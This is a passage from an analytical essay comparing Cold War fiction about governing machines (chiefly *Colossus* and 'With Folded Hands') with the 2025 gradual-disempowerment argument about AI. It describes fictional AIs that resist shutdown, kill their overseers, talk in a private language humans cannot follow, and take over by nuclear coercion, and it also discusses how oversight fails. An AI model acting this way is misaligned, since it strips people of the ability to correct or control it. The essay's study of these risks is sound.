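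Each of these qualities addresses a real worry about people. A President warned of an attack might have fifteen minutes to decide, probably after being woken in the night. An officer might panic or go mad, like the base commander in Kubrick's film, or a foreign agent might blackmail him. In SAGE, the Air Force's real air-defence network, officers made the final decision, but Colossus makes it without them.

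The President adds that Colossus "cannot act at all so long as there is no threat", but Colossus decides what counts as a threat. He also presents its lack of emotions as a safeguard, though fear stops people from starting wars as well as making them fire too soon.

Forbin switches Colossus on alone, walks out and closes a bombproof door behind him. A nuclear reactor inside the mountain powers the machine, and a belt of radiation keeps people away. The January 1967 review in Kirkus Reviews quotes Jones's novel: "no human being can touch Colossus". USC's *Evil AI @ The Movies* contrasts Colossus with HAL 9000, the murderous computer in Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), which an astronaut deactivates. Forbin's team gave Colossus no off switch because they wanted to keep out intruders, presumably Soviet ones.

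Jones gives the designers good reason to worry. Jack Fisher, one of the mathematicians who run the project, is a Soviet spy. If Fisher's job had given him access to an off switch, Moscow would have had access to it too.

The seal also makes the threat of retaliation more believable. The economist Thomas Schelling had argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a side in a conflict can gain by giving up its freedom to back down. An enemy might gamble that a President would hesitate to destroy Moscow after losing Washington, but it could not expect hesitation from a machine that the President can't reach.

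This argument doesn't justify building a machine that nobody can switch off. Deterrence requires that a frightened President can't cancel a retaliation at the last minute, but it still allows for people to repair the machine. The designers could have fitted a lock that opened only if several keyholders agreed. If there were five, and each had a one in twenty chance of being a spy, independently of the others, the chance that all five were spies would be one in 3.2 million. An enemy could still have opened the lock by threatening all five, which is a real weakness, but Forbin had options besides giving Fisher alone a switch or having no switch.

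Speed was also a weaker reason than it looks. By 1967 the United States had forty-one submarines carrying nuclear missiles, and most of those at sea could have survived a surprise attack. A President could therefore have waited to find out whether a warning was true before responding.

Moria Reviews' *Colossus* calls it almost impossible to believe that the military would hand everything over to a machine that nobody had tested, or even switched on before. Wiener had pointed out that nobody can train a machine on real nuclear wars, but Forbin could have run Colossus for a year connected to dummy missiles. The failures of the first day would then have been harmless, unless Colossus had noticed that the missiles were dummies.

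### "There is another system"

In the film, Colossus's first message warns that another system exists and gives its coordinates. The CIA had noticed signs of a large Soviet defence project without knowing what it was. The Soviet government soon announces Guardian, a computer with the same job. Frame Rated's *Colossus* points out that Guardian is even harder to attack, because the Soviets have spread it over several computers in different places.

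Colossus has done what its builders wanted and found a threat that human analysts had missed. When somebody asks how, Forbin can only answer that it may be built better than they thought. Nobody asks which reports it combined or what it inferred from them, although this would have been an easy time to ask.

The novel gives more signs that Colossus has outgrown its design. It processes data over 100 times faster than Forbin's team expected, according to the book description on Risingshadow. Then it asks to communicate with Guardian, though according to the publisher Hachette's summary, a computer like this should not be able to ask for anything. Forbin is concerned but agrees because he sees the request as part of defending the country.

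HILOBROW's *KLAATU YOU (41)* (2020) describes how the film's scientists react to each of these surprises. When Colossus learns at an unfathomable pace, they say it is exceeding expectations. When it finds a Soviet counterpart, they remark that the history of science is full of simultaneous discoveries. They resemble Vonnegut's Paul Proteus, who mistakes a checkers machine's blunders for deep strategy, except that Colossus really is getting cleverer. Their mistake is to assume that anything the machine does beyond their plans is an improvement, when a weapon that makes its own requests is a reason to stop and look.

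### A language only two machines can read

Both governments agree to connect the machines. The American President hopes to learn what Guardian can do, and each side takes precautions to protect its secrets.

The machines begin with elementary multiplication, sending statements such as 2 × 1 = 2, which amuses the scientists. This is a sensible way to build a shared language, because both machines can already do arithmetic and so each can work out what the other's symbols for "two", "times" and "equals" mean. With those symbols they can define others, then state theorems, then name the theorems and use the names in longer statements. The scientists can follow at first because they know the same arithmetic. But the exchange soon reaches mathematics that nobody on Earth knows, and then what USC's *Colossus* calls an "intersystem language" that only the two computers understand.

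The scientists fall behind because the machines communicate quickly and in a language that is hard to follow. A good leased telephone line of the late 1960s carried about 2,400 bits, or 300 characters, a second. That is roughly 180,000 words an hour, which would take one person twelve hours to read. Twelve people could therefore have kept up if the machines had used plain English. But each new word in the machines' language depended on thousands of earlier definitions, so a reader who missed one definition would lose everything that followed from it.

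People could therefore follow the computers' working when the link opened, but within hours they no longer could. Asimov's engineers lost that ability over ten generations of machines, each of which required human planning. Forbin's team controlled the line, so they could have kept the ability for longer, perhaps by slowing the line down, or by making the computers use an agreed code and cutting off any message that departed from it. The governments took careful precautions to protect their secrets, but nobody had considered whether people would understand the conversation.

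The President and the Soviet leader agree to cut the line between the computers for fear that they are trading military secrets. By then the computers have already exchanged a great deal.

### Missiles and dummy warheads

Both computers demand that the line be restored. A display in the control room shows Colossus trying one route after another through the telephone network. When the leaders refuse, Colossus and Guardian threaten unspecified "action". The scientists assume the computers are bluffing until each one launches a missile at the other's country.

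The leaders give in and reconnect the machines, but in the film they do so too late to save the Siberian town. Both governments then lie about what happened. The Americans announce that a test missile went off course and destroyed itself, and the Soviets say that a meteorite hit the town. By lying, the officials hide the problem with Colossus from everyone who might have helped them.

Forbin flies to Rome for a secret meeting with Kuprin, Guardian's designer. The computers find out and order Soviet agents to kill Kuprin, threatening Moscow if they refuse, and Forbin has to go home. From then on, cameras and microphones watch him day and night. He persuades Colossus that he needs private evenings with a colleague, Cleo Markham, who pretends to be his mistress and carries messages for him. This comic episode is the only time in the film that anyone deceives Colossus for long. The deception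 works because Colossus, built for defence, has to rely on Forbin's word about what a man needs.

The conspirators cannot get at the computer, so they try to disable its weapons. Soldiers still have to service the missiles, and during routine visits they can replace the device that triggers the warhead with a dummy. The two governments expect this to take three years. When Colossus orders them to aim their missiles at countries outside its control, they see a chance to finish much sooner. Some less patient programmers try to overload Colossus with a modified test program, but they fail, and Colossus has them shot.

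The dummy warheads are a better idea, because the sealed machine still needs people for one thing, servicing its missiles. But almost every replacement has to go unnoticed. The United States had 1,054 land-based missiles in 1970. If each replacement carried only a one in a thousand risk of discovery, the chance of Colossus noticing at least one would be about 65 per cent, before counting the Soviet missiles. Until the soldiers had replaced nearly all the warheads, Colossus could respond to a discovery by using the live ones that remained. It has been watching the soldiers all along, and it explodes warheads in two silos during its first broadcast to the world.

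### Three checks lost in different ways

In Colossus, people lose all three ways of checking a machine. Before the story begins, the designers deliberately made the computer impossible to override, for a reason they could defend. The scientists later lost the ability to follow the computers' working by accident, within hours, because they had let the computers choose their own language.

People never lose the ability to judge what Colossus does. Anybody can see that a town has been destroyed. Forbin knows exactly what Colossus has done and thinks it monstrous, but any attempt to act on that opinion will kill more people. His problem is the opposite of Colonel Grady's in *Fail-Safe*, because he knows what he should do but has no means of doing it.

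Colossus then weakens the other two checks as well. According to Defense.info, it kills people who know enough to threaten it, which leaves Forbin almost alone as an expert. It also takes over the world's radio and television stations for its address, so anyone judging its later results will probably have to rely on what it tells them.

The President also hands over accountability along with the work. He announces that the country's defence "has been the responsibility of a machine" since three o'clock that morning, whereas Alfvén's ministers went on signing their names on the tape.

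### "This object is attained"

In its broadcast, Colossus calls itself the voice of world control and offers people a choice between obeying and dying. It says it was built to prevent war and that "this object is attained". It promises to end famine, overpopulation and disease, and predicts that people will one day defend it out of self-interest.

Colossus's plan resembles the President's own. In a speech that Frame Rated quotes, the President said there must first be peace, and hoped that humanity would then eliminate famine and suffering and reach "the human millennium". Colossus uses the same phrase and follows the same order.

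Whether Colossus has prevented war depends on what "war" means. No country can now attack another, which most people in 1970 would have called peace. But Colossus fires nuclear missiles at people until their governments obey, which is what armies do in war, except that one side can't fight back. It is also too early to credit Colossus with preventing war. The United States and the Soviet Union had already gone twenty-five years without fighting each other, so a few more weeks are no evidence that Colossus does better.

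Colossus admits to killing thousands and says that it did so to save millions later. If nuclear war had a 1 per cent chance of happening each year and would kill 100 million people, it would kill an average of a million people a year, so ending the risk would save far more lives than the few thousand lost. Nobody knows the real chance, but the figures are not absurd.

However, the deaths did not achieve this. Once Colossus and Guardian were cooperating, neither had any reason to attack the other's country, so the risk of a war between the superpowers had almost disappeared before anybody died. Colossus killed people because their governments had cut the telephone line between the two computers. It could fairly reply that the old danger would have returned without the line, but it could have proved that it was not bluffing by firing its first missile into empty ocean instead of at an oil field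 with a town beside it.

Colossus also says that freedom is an illusion and that people will lose only the emotion of pride. But they would also lose the chance to correct its mistakes. If its plan for ending famine recommended a crop that failed, farmers might see the problem before any computer did, but they could not safely refuse to plant it.

*Colossus* recalls the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people should submit to an absolute ruler to escape a war of everyone against everyone. Hobbes even held that a promise of obedience made to a conqueror in fear of death is binding. But he thought a king had a reason to look after his subjects, since a king whose people are poor and weak is poor and weak himself. Colossus needs some people to build and repair things, and gets their work by threatening them. It has a reason to protect everyone else's health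 only if its instructions require it.

### The goal, the power or the missing switch

Sci-fi interfaces' *Report Card* (2019) observes that Colossus does exactly what its makers programmed it to do. Forbin himself warns his colleagues that it takes words literally. On this view the fault is in the goal, "prevent war", which leaves out everything that people would refuse to give up for peace. Wiener had warned about this kind of instruction in 1960. Scott, a reviewer for the magazine Strange Horizons, adds that because people cause wars, a machine that must prevent all war has to control people.

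The University of Sydney's reviewer adds that Colossus has to survive to carry out its mission, so protecting itself comes first. Calvin reached the same conclusion about Asimov's Machines. Colossus doesn't need a lust for power or a survival instinct to resist its owners, and a machine with almost any other lasting goal would have the same reason to do so.

A more careful goal would have helped only if the designers had got it completely right before they sealed the computer in. They would have had to define war, say how many deaths were acceptable and anticipate Guardian, which they did not know existed. Programmers normally find such omissions by running a program, and then fix them.

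Giving Colossus control of the missiles seems to me the larger fault. If an officer had to turn a key before any missile could fire, a Colossus with the same goal and intelligence would still have found Guardian and might still have asked for the link. After losing the link, it could still have demanded it back. It might also have tried to persuade or mislead the officers, which is a real danger, but it could not have destroyed a town within minutes of a refusal.

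An off switch could have prevented the disaster only in the short period between the first unreadable message and the first threat, and only if somebody had found the unreadable message alarming. On the first day nobody would have used it, because everything Colossus did looked like success. By the time people wanted to use it, Colossus controlled missiles and would have treated any approach to the switch as an attack. But the lack of a switch explains why the disaster is permanent. With a switch or a lock, people might have had a second chance after finding a way to neutralise the missiles.

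SF Encyclopedia's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* takes the film's message to be that it is better to be human and idiotic, even at the risk of a third world war, than to surrender our autonomy to machines. The film makes this choice look simpler than it is by showing almost nothing of what Colossus can do for people. Sci-fi interfaces' *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI* notes that viewers have very little evidence that Colossus knows what it is doing or that its methods are sound. Forbin's "Never!" would have been much harder to say if the film had shown ten years of peace and full harvests.

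USC's essay also criticises the film for letting Forbin and his colleagues escape blame. The film treats the disaster as something computers do, when particular people chose to seal the mountain, skip the tests and open the line. According to Moria Reviews, a modern version would make Forbin the villain. He is slightly less to blame in Jones's novel, where he at least objected.

### Williamson's humanoids and the inventor who locked himself out

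Jack Williamson had already written about a machine protected even from its maker in his long story "With Folded Hands", published in Astounding Science Fiction in July 1947. His robots have a better goal than Colossus does, and they have no missiles.

Underhill, who sells clumsy household androids in a small town, finds that a new firm nearby is offering sleek black robots called humanoids, whose Prime Directive is "To Serve and Obey, and Guard Men from Harm". They need no human salesmen. One of them explains that they are all one, because a single great brain on a distant planet, Wing IV, controls every unit. The humanoids offer free trials, and people who try them gladly sign over their property in exchange for being looked after. A humanoid sweetly tells Underhill, "You have no choice, really," when he refuses to give up his business.

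The humanoids cause no violence. The bank stops lending to Underhill because it prefers the new firm, his salesman quits because his own humanoid has told him he needn't work, and a humanoid traffic officer politely tells Underhill that driving is too dangerous for humans. At home, according to Troynovant, the humanoids won't let his wife cook because kitchens contain sharp tools and hot surfaces.

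Underhill's lodger, an old man named Sledge, turns out to have invented the humanoids. His earlier discoveries had led to a weapon that devastated Wing IV, and he built the humanoids so that nobody could use machines for war again. He did not trust people to leave the Prime Directive alone, so he protected the central brain against all human tampering, including his own. When he saw what the humanoids were doing to people and tried to change the Directive, these defences kept him out. He has been running from the humanoids for nearly fifty years.

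Forbin's team and Sledge had the same decent motive. Each had seen, or feared, what people do with weapons, and concluded that the safest machine was one that people could not interfere with. Both mistakenly assumed that the only errors worth guarding against would come from later interference, when the error was already in the machine.

Sledge's case casts more doubt on the idea that a better goal would have saved Forbin. He told his machines to obey people, but the instruction to guard people from harm overrides obedience, as the First Law does for Asimov's robots. Nearly everything people enjoy carries some risk of harm, so the machines have grounds to forbid it. A humanoid also tells Underhill that they "cannot injure any human being, unless to prevent greater injury to another", and Colossus later gives the same excuse for killing thousands.

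The humanoids also make it impossible to judge their rule by asking the people who live under it, who would all say it was good for them. Sledge builds a weapon in Underhill's garage apartment to destroy the humanoids' central brain from a distance, but it fails. The humanoids operate on his brain, and he wakes up cheerful and convinced that his invention was a delusion. Underhill then tells them that he is perfectly happy, because he's afraid of the same operation. Colossus predicts a similar change in Forbin, telling him that he will come to regard it with respect, awe and even love, but it has no surgeons to force the change and has to wait for it.

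Stoddard's *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, written for a libertarian society that gave Williamson's story an award in 2018, treats the story as part of a conversation in which science-fiction writers comment on one another's work. Troynovant also contrasts it with Asimov, who considered the fear of robots ignorant and superstitious. Williamson wasn't afraid that robots would attack people, and thought their eagerness to help was more dangerous. The humanoids' world is peaceful and prosperous, like the one Asimov described three years later in the same magazine. The main difference is that Williamson's hero hates it.

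Williamson's takeover is also more believable than Jones's in one respect, because the humanoids need only customers who each have a sensible reason to sign, while Colossus needs a government foolish enough to give it every missile at once. But the humanoids' central brain knows everything and the robots never break down, so Williamson avoids the question of whether such service could work.

### Reception and sequels

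Kirkus Reviews praised Jones for handling his material "with precision and assurance". Universal made the film before *2001* came out and then held it back. According to USC's film page, the reason was the film's grimness, but according to the University of Sydney's review, the studio did not want it to compete with *2001*. TCM's *The Forbin Project* lists *The Day the World Changed Hands* among the film's working titles.

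The film opened in a single New York cinema in May 1970, without publicity, and took $7,473 in its first week. Universal withdrew it and brought it back later that year with the computer's name in the title, but recorded takings were only about $309,000, against a budget of $2 million. Reviews were better, and the film received a Hugo nomination. It has since gained a reputation as one of the better films about computers. Jovial Jay sees its influence in *WarGames* and possibly *The Terminator*, and HILOBROW calls the television series *Person of Interest* (2011–2016) "essentially Colossus fan fiction". The historian Paul Edwards discusses it in *The Closed World* (1996), which, according to the review in Tech Monitor, links such films with the Cold War and its computers.

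Frame Rated reports that Sargent wanted the audience to begin by fearing that the machine would take over and to end by fearing that it wouldn't. Few viewers seem to have made that change, probably because Colossus has people shot outside their office and leaves the bodies there for a day.

Jones himself went further in that direction in *The Fall of Colossus* (1974), set some years after the takeover. The computer has kept its promises. The extract in BingeBooks' *The Fall of Colossus* describes a world without war or famine, in which governments have disbanded their armed forces and put the labour into reconstruction. Colossus has destroyed one or two centres of resistance with nuclear missiles, and most people approved. Hachette's *The Fall of Colossus*, a publisher's summary, adds that Colossus has banned art, that surveillance is constant, and that a Sect worships it as a god while a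 secret Fellowship works to destroy it. In the 1966 novel, Colossus predicted that people would come to defend it, and in the sequel most of them do.

The Fellowship wins, and Colossus stops working just as Martians arrive. In *Colossus and the Crab* (1977), the Martians want half of the Earth's oxygen, and taking it would kill nearly a quarter of humanity. Colossus had made armed forces unnecessary, so people gave them up and now cannot defend themselves without it. Forbin dies destroying the oxygen collector, and the Martians and a revived Colossus agree on a slower method that spares human life. At the end, according to EBSCO's *The Colossus Trilogy*, Colossus remains the guardian of humanity until people have learned enough to guard themselves, though Jones does not say who will decide when they have.

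## How the stories compare with the argument about gradual disempowerment

Colossus announces its rule in a broadcast to the world. Researchers who write about gradual disempowerment expect no such announcement, because they think people could lose control of their civilisation without any machine trying to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) contrast this with the usual accounts of AI catastrophe, in which machines suddenly outmanoeuvre or betray their makers. They argue that steady improvement would be enough if it produced machines that could outcompete people in almost every part of society.

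### The argument step by step

The argument begins with why institutions serve people. Citizens can vote a government out, and customers can take their money elsewhere. A company also needs staff, and a state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so a company that drives its staff away or a state that ruins its taxpayers hurts itself, even if nobody protests. This second pressure is called implicit alignment, and Hobbes counted on it to make kings look after their subjects.

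AI weakens this pressure by replacing people. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and workers moved to others. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete with people in almost everything, including decisions, art and companionship, which would leave few tasks to move to. In their example, a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits instead of its citizens' labour would have little reason to care whether those citizens had a say.

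Political scientists have long made a similar claim about governments that depend on oil revenue. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can outlast the need that helped to create them. But Norway is an imperfect test, because Norwegians still work and pay tax.

Pensioners are a harder case for the argument. They supply little labour, yet governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote in large numbers. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that the workers who pay for pensions expect to draw them later and have parents who already do. If so, the pensioners' position depends on the workers' labour being needed.

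Competition may then push managers to hand decisions to AI even if they would rather keep people in charge, because a firm that keeps a human team loses customers to a rival whose AI sets prices and orders stock better. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, describes the same pressure and predicts that replacing human managers will come to seem inevitable, although not because "anyone consciously aims to surrender authority".

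AI decisions also become harder to check. Suppose a bank's AI decides a thousand loan applications an hour, and a clerk needs twenty minutes to check one. The clerk would need about 42 eight-hour days to check a single hour's decisions. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people may therefore need AI to review what AI decides, which leaves them trusting the reviewer. The clerk could instead check a random sample. If fifty decisions, about two days' work, contained no mistakes, the true error rate would very probably be below 6 per cent. This would work well for catching common mistakes, but it would probably miss a flaw that affects one applicant in a thousand.

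Kulveit and colleagues then consider the objection that people would notice the process and stop it. They answer that when people lose influence over the economy, culture or the state, they find it harder to keep influence over the other two. If a government tries to protect human jobs, companies that profit from replacing people can spend money to change the policy and public opinion. If they succeed, they earn more and can spend more next time. AI also gives states new influence over what people believe and do, which makes it harder for citizens to organise.

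Kulveit and colleagues think that formal democracy could survive but have no effect. Parliaments would still sit and citizens would still vote, but officials would depend on AI for advice and administration, and the state would no longer depend on its voters.

The milder outcome is relative disempowerment, as in Vonnegut's Homestead. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms. People need a lot of land, energy and food, and a civilisation that no longer needs them might use these resources for something else. Kulveit and colleagues regard the loss of influence as global and permanent, and think it could end in extinction.

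*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that making each AI obey its designers would not prevent humans from gradually losing power. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's six co-authors and a former team lead at the AI company Anthropic, defended the claim in an interview with Rob Wiblin in August 2025. In his essay *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz expects disempowerment by default unless something worse happens first. He expects people to hand over power voluntarily, little by little, and doubts that they would survive it for long.

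Commenters on the forum LessWrong, where *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* also appeared, disagreed about how much technical work could achieve. One considered the current technical plans necessary but insufficient. Another objected that this was just the sort of problem that corrigibility, the disposition of an AI to let people correct it, was meant for. Corrigibility would keep correction possible, but it would not give a firm any reason to correct its AI while its rivals did not correct theirs.

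### The six cases side by side

| Case | What people delegate | Why | Which way of checking fails | Whose aims the machine serves | Can people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) | Planning the world's production | To end war, shortages and unemployment | Following the working; overriding has no effect because the Machines allow for it | Humanity's, as the Machines judge them, if Calvin is right | Probably not, since the Machines remove their opponents from influential posts |
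| *Player Piano* (1952) | Output, prices and the choice of who works | Wartime shortage of workers, later efficiency | Judging the result, because managers measure only costs and output | The managers' idea of efficiency | They try, and the revolt fails |
| Multivac stories (1955–1961) | Elections, crime prevention, the conduct of a war | Speed, safety and convenience | Judging the result in "Franchise"; following the working in "The Feeling of Power"; officials secretly override the machine in "The Machine That Won the War" | Usually the government's; in one story its own wish to die | Sometimes, as when a congressman relearns arithmetic |
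| *The Tale of the Big Computer* (1966) | Office work, management, courts, medicine and finally government | Human slowness, convenience and competition | Following the working, then judging the result; people give up overriding by choice | People's at first, later the computers' own | Once, after the collapse, but not after computers learn to repair themselves |
| *Fail-Safe* (1962) | Sending the order to attack | Speed, and protection against a false recall | Overriding, once the crew has passed its limit | Nobody's, because the order is a fault | Not the attack, though governments can still change the system |
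| *Colossus* (1966) | Command of the nuclear missiles | Speed, calm and deterrence | Overriding, by design; then following the working | Its makers' order to prevent war, taken literally | Not until the sequel |

### Comfort, formal offices and lost skills

In the first four cases, people stay comfortable long after they lose their say, and perhaps permanently. This is relative disempowerment. Their comfort helps to explain why so few of them object, and it also raises the question of whether they should.

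Matthew Barnett, in a comment on Kulveit's announcement of the paper, argued that gradual and peaceful disempowerment could be good from an impartial ethical perspective. His main example was the aristocracy, which lost influence because of the Industrial Revolution, a change most people do not think was bad. Susan Calvin takes a similar view of the Machines.

The example supports Barnett on relative disempowerment but not on absolute disempowerment. Aristocrats lost their rank but kept their legal rights and usually much of their property, and they later had the same vote as everyone else. The people who replaced them were human and also needed farmland and clean water. An economy of machines might share no such needs with the people it displaced.

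The stories most clearly resemble the argument when they show political offices surviving as a formality. Vonnegut's President dedicates a computer that does his planning, and Asimov's Ching calls his own post a sinecure. Alfvén goes furthest, because his citizens gain an equal vote in parliament and leave a device to cast it. A country could have every right on a list of democratic rights and still be governed this way. To detect this, an observer would have to check whether changes in what citizens want ever change what the government does.

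Lost skills matter more in the stories than in the argument. The congressman in "The Feeling of Power" has never seen long multiplication, and Alfvén's survivors starve while the knowledge they need sits in dead computers. Both writers blame people's loss of skill or knowledge, which schooling could partly repair. Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss that relearning old skills would not prevent, because people might be as skilled as they are today, or more so, and still lose their place to machines that do the work for less.

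The stories are more useful as examples of reviewers who depend on machines. Gulliman relies on Multivac's report about itself, and Alfvén's managing director relies on accounts that the computer keeps.

The loan clerk's bank would have the same problem if it bought its reviewing AI from the company that supplied the first one. If each system misses one bad decision in ten and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one bad decision in a hundred. But if they make the same mistakes because they learned from the same data, adding the reviewer may change nothing. It therefore matters less whether people need AI to check AI than whether the checker has its own source of information, as NORAD's satellites did in 1980.

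### What most of the stories leave out

Competing firms hardly appear in the stories. Asimov's Machines direct every company, and the business leaders in *Player Piano* have done away with competition. Both writers had central planning in mind, as did most people around 1950 who worried about machines that govern.

Leaving out competition between firms affects the remedy. If one planner runs the economy, a single decision could in principle remove it, and Vonnegut's rebels can attack a single computer in a single cavern. A hundred competing firms offer no such target. All of them might prefer that everyone keep human managers, yet each would gain by being the only one to automate. An agreement or a law could hold them all back, but somebody would have to enforce it across borders.

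Most of the stories also have only one computer, or a few that act together, so they show little of how systems interfere with one another. The cyberneticists' idea of feedback would have suited this subject. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives a real example, the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when a single large sell order set off more selling by high-speed trading programs. Leading American share indices fell and recovered within half an hour, and almost $1 trillion of market value temporarily disappeared.

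Each program did roughly what its owner wanted. Chin uses the crash as a precedent for gradual loss of control, because traders had taken years to adopt the programs that failed in minutes. But prices recovered, so the crash is better evidence for sudden accidents in automated systems than for a lasting loss of influence.

Third, most of the stories don't show harm that happens without a single decision-maker. Readers like to know who is to blame, and a computer with a plan gives them a clear culprit. The Machines ruin Vrasayana, Multivac sends a boy to destroy Multivac itself, and Colossus fires the missile. *Fail-Safe* is the main exception, because its disaster comes from a cheap component and several sensible rules, and nobody involved wants it. *Player Piano* is a partial exception. EPICAC sets the numbers, but Bud Calhoun loses his job through a suggestion scheme, a punched card and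 a list of posts already filled, and each clerk he meets is polite to him.

### Alfvén comes closest, and Colossus is furthest away

Alfvén's history includes most of the parts of the argument that the other stories lack. In it, firms adopt computers because their rivals have. Reforms benefit individuals but harm society as a whole. The end of compulsory schooling, for example, leaves few citizens able to understand proposed laws. The last chapter also describes the shift from relative to absolute disempowerment.

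Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose their usefulness first and, as a result, their influence. In Alfvén's story, however, people lose their influence while the computers still need programmers and maintenance men, and that need ends only later.

The order of events in Alfvén's story does not fit easily with the 2025 argument. If being needed protects people, his programmers should have kept some say, but they kept very little. One possible answer is that they could have stopped the computers at any time but never agreed on a reason to. Implicit alignment would then explain why institutions treat useful people tolerably well, but not who governs.

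Vonnegut comes closer to the argument on economics. His government collects in taxes what industry once paid in wages, and is very nearly the state that Kulveit and colleagues describe. But his economy has no rival firms, and a world war starts the change, so the novel is better at explaining what happens to people whom nobody needs than how they came to be unneeded.

*Colossus* is at the other extreme. Chin describes sudden loss of control as the work of a single capable AI whose actions lead directly to harm. Gradual loss of control involves many systems and people, nobody intends the result, and causes feed back into one another. Jones's story fits the sudden kind on nearly every point. It has a second computer, but that one soon joins the first. The American government gives Colossus control of its missiles in a day and regrets it almost at once.

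In *Colossus*, ordinary work goes on as before, but the machine threatens to kill the people it still needs if they stop cooperating. Implicit alignment is weak protection against a ruler who can make that threat, as forced labourers under human rulers have found. People in the film also easily notice that they have lost control, whereas the gradual argument is mostly about how hard that loss is to notice.

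### Jedlička's objection and Vonnegut's revolt

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that people would put up with all this. Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises both Kulveit and colleagues and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who argued in 2025 that lesser harms from AI could accumulate until society collapses. He credits both accounts with bringing economics, politics and culture into a debate that had been mostly about technology, but he thinks they treat society as a passive audience.

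His main complaint is that in both accounts each feedback loop makes matters worse. Societies also produce negative feedback, the correcting kind that Wiener described. People interpret what is happening to them, form organisations and fight back, and their opponents organise too.

Jedlička's historical examples are the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm labourers destroyed threshing machines. He sees early signs of similar resistance in hunger strikes against AI companies, attempts to spoil training data, and the protective rules on AI that American screenwriters won after their 2023 strike. The workers now at risk are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, and "anti-AI radicals",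 who have lost theirs.

He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stricter rules and a stronger tradition of social protection than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls China's economy. Disempowerment would have to happen despite all these differences to be global and permanent.

Jedlička proposes a "social singularity", a break in social life caused by the expectation of very powerful AI before the AI exists. If enough people believe such a machine is coming, their actions may delay or stop it, which would make the prediction self-defeating. Dubarle argued in 1948 that a governing machine needed a public that was either unaware or willing, and Jedlička in effect argues that the public will be neither.

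He is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people would not coordinate against the process. He mentions in passing that they expect AI-equipped security forces to suppress a revolt. But he is right that they give far more attention to the pressures to adopt AI than to the people who might resist, and a forecast without strikes and elections omits much of what has shaped history.

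Vonnegut includes an organised resistance, the Ghost Shirt Society, whose rising fails because the managers no longer need the rebels' labour. Asimov's Society for Humanity and Alfvén's obstructive bureaucrats are also opponents of a sort, and they lose in the end.

The disagreement between Jedlička and Kulveit therefore depends on timing. Jedlička's examples come from periods when employers still needed the protesters or people like them. Studios in 2023 could not make their programmes without writers. English farmers in 1830 needed labourers at harvest, and Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, whose history of the Swing Riots Jedlička cites, judged that threshing machines did not return on the old scale after the riots. The Luddites had much less success. The government sent soldiers against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death.

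Resistance may change the course of events, as Jedlička expects, if it comes while people's labour still matters, but if it comes as late as it does in Ilium, violence may be their only option. Jedlička says that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest breaks out, and that a suppressed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades. These concessions bring his view closer to Vonnegut's than his criticism of the gradual scenarios suggests.

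### Whether fiction is evidence

Vonnegut's riot is fictional, so its failure is not evidence of how a real one would end. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made this point in general terms in a 2003 talk, according to LessWrong's *Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He developed it in an essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, published on 16 October 2007 according to MinibearRex (2011), in *[SEQ RERUN] The Logical Fallacy of Generalizing from Fictional Evidence*. Yudkowsky reports that when he tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, people mentioned the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots more than half the time.

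He objects that they treat a film as a case from history, as though it had happened on another planet, and ask whether it will happen here. He does not accuse them of believing the films. He caught himself doing the same when somebody cited a weak character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence about brain implants. He protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was defending the facts about a person who did not exist.

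Yudkowsky's strongest reason for not treating stories as predictions is that they don't include probabilities. A forecaster can say that a war is unlikely or that nobody knows, but a novelist has to choose what happens. Each added detail makes a story more vivid but less likely to come true. If a plot depends on ten independent events, each with an 80 per cent chance, the chance that all ten happen is about 11 per cent.

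He also worries about what a story leads people to discuss. Picking out one future from 2¹⁰⁰ takes 100 bits of evidence, each of which halves the number of possibilities, and the first 98 bits only narrow the field to four. Somebody who opens with "Will it be like *The Matrix*?" has skipped nearly all of that work. By the same reasoning, a discussion that begins with *Colossus* will tend to be about a single machine with a plan, and people may look for a hidden means of control when they should be examining a market.

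The objection fully applies to any claim that six stories make disempowerment more probable. The stories are not independent observations, because several of the writers drew on the same ideas from Wiener and the same Cold War, and science-fiction writers read one another. The six works were also chosen because people in them cannot check a computer, so this shared feature is a result of the selection.

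More modestly, a story can refute a claim that something cannot happen, because that takes only one coherent counterexample, even an unlikely one. Williamson's humanoids, for instance, are a counterexample to the idea that a machine with a good goal could never take away people's freedom.

A reader still has to check whether the author set up the plot to produce its outcome. Vonnegut has EPICAC decide what everyone may buy, and Jones writes a government that never tests Colossus. Both plots would go differently without these choices.

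Forecasters also use invented scenarios. Chin illustrates sudden loss of control with a fictional account in which an AI makes bioweapons and builds drones, and expects some readers to find the details unrealistic. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario is also a chain of steps, so like a novel's plot it becomes less likely with each one. But they state each step as a general claim that economists can compare with figures for wages, taxes and employment, which is not possible for a fictional event such as the riddle the Shah put to EPICAC.

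### Likeness and influence

A story may resemble a later argument because later writers borrowed from it, or because two people thinking about the same machines reached similar conclusions. Showing that they borrowed requires finding a writer in the present debate who cites the story.

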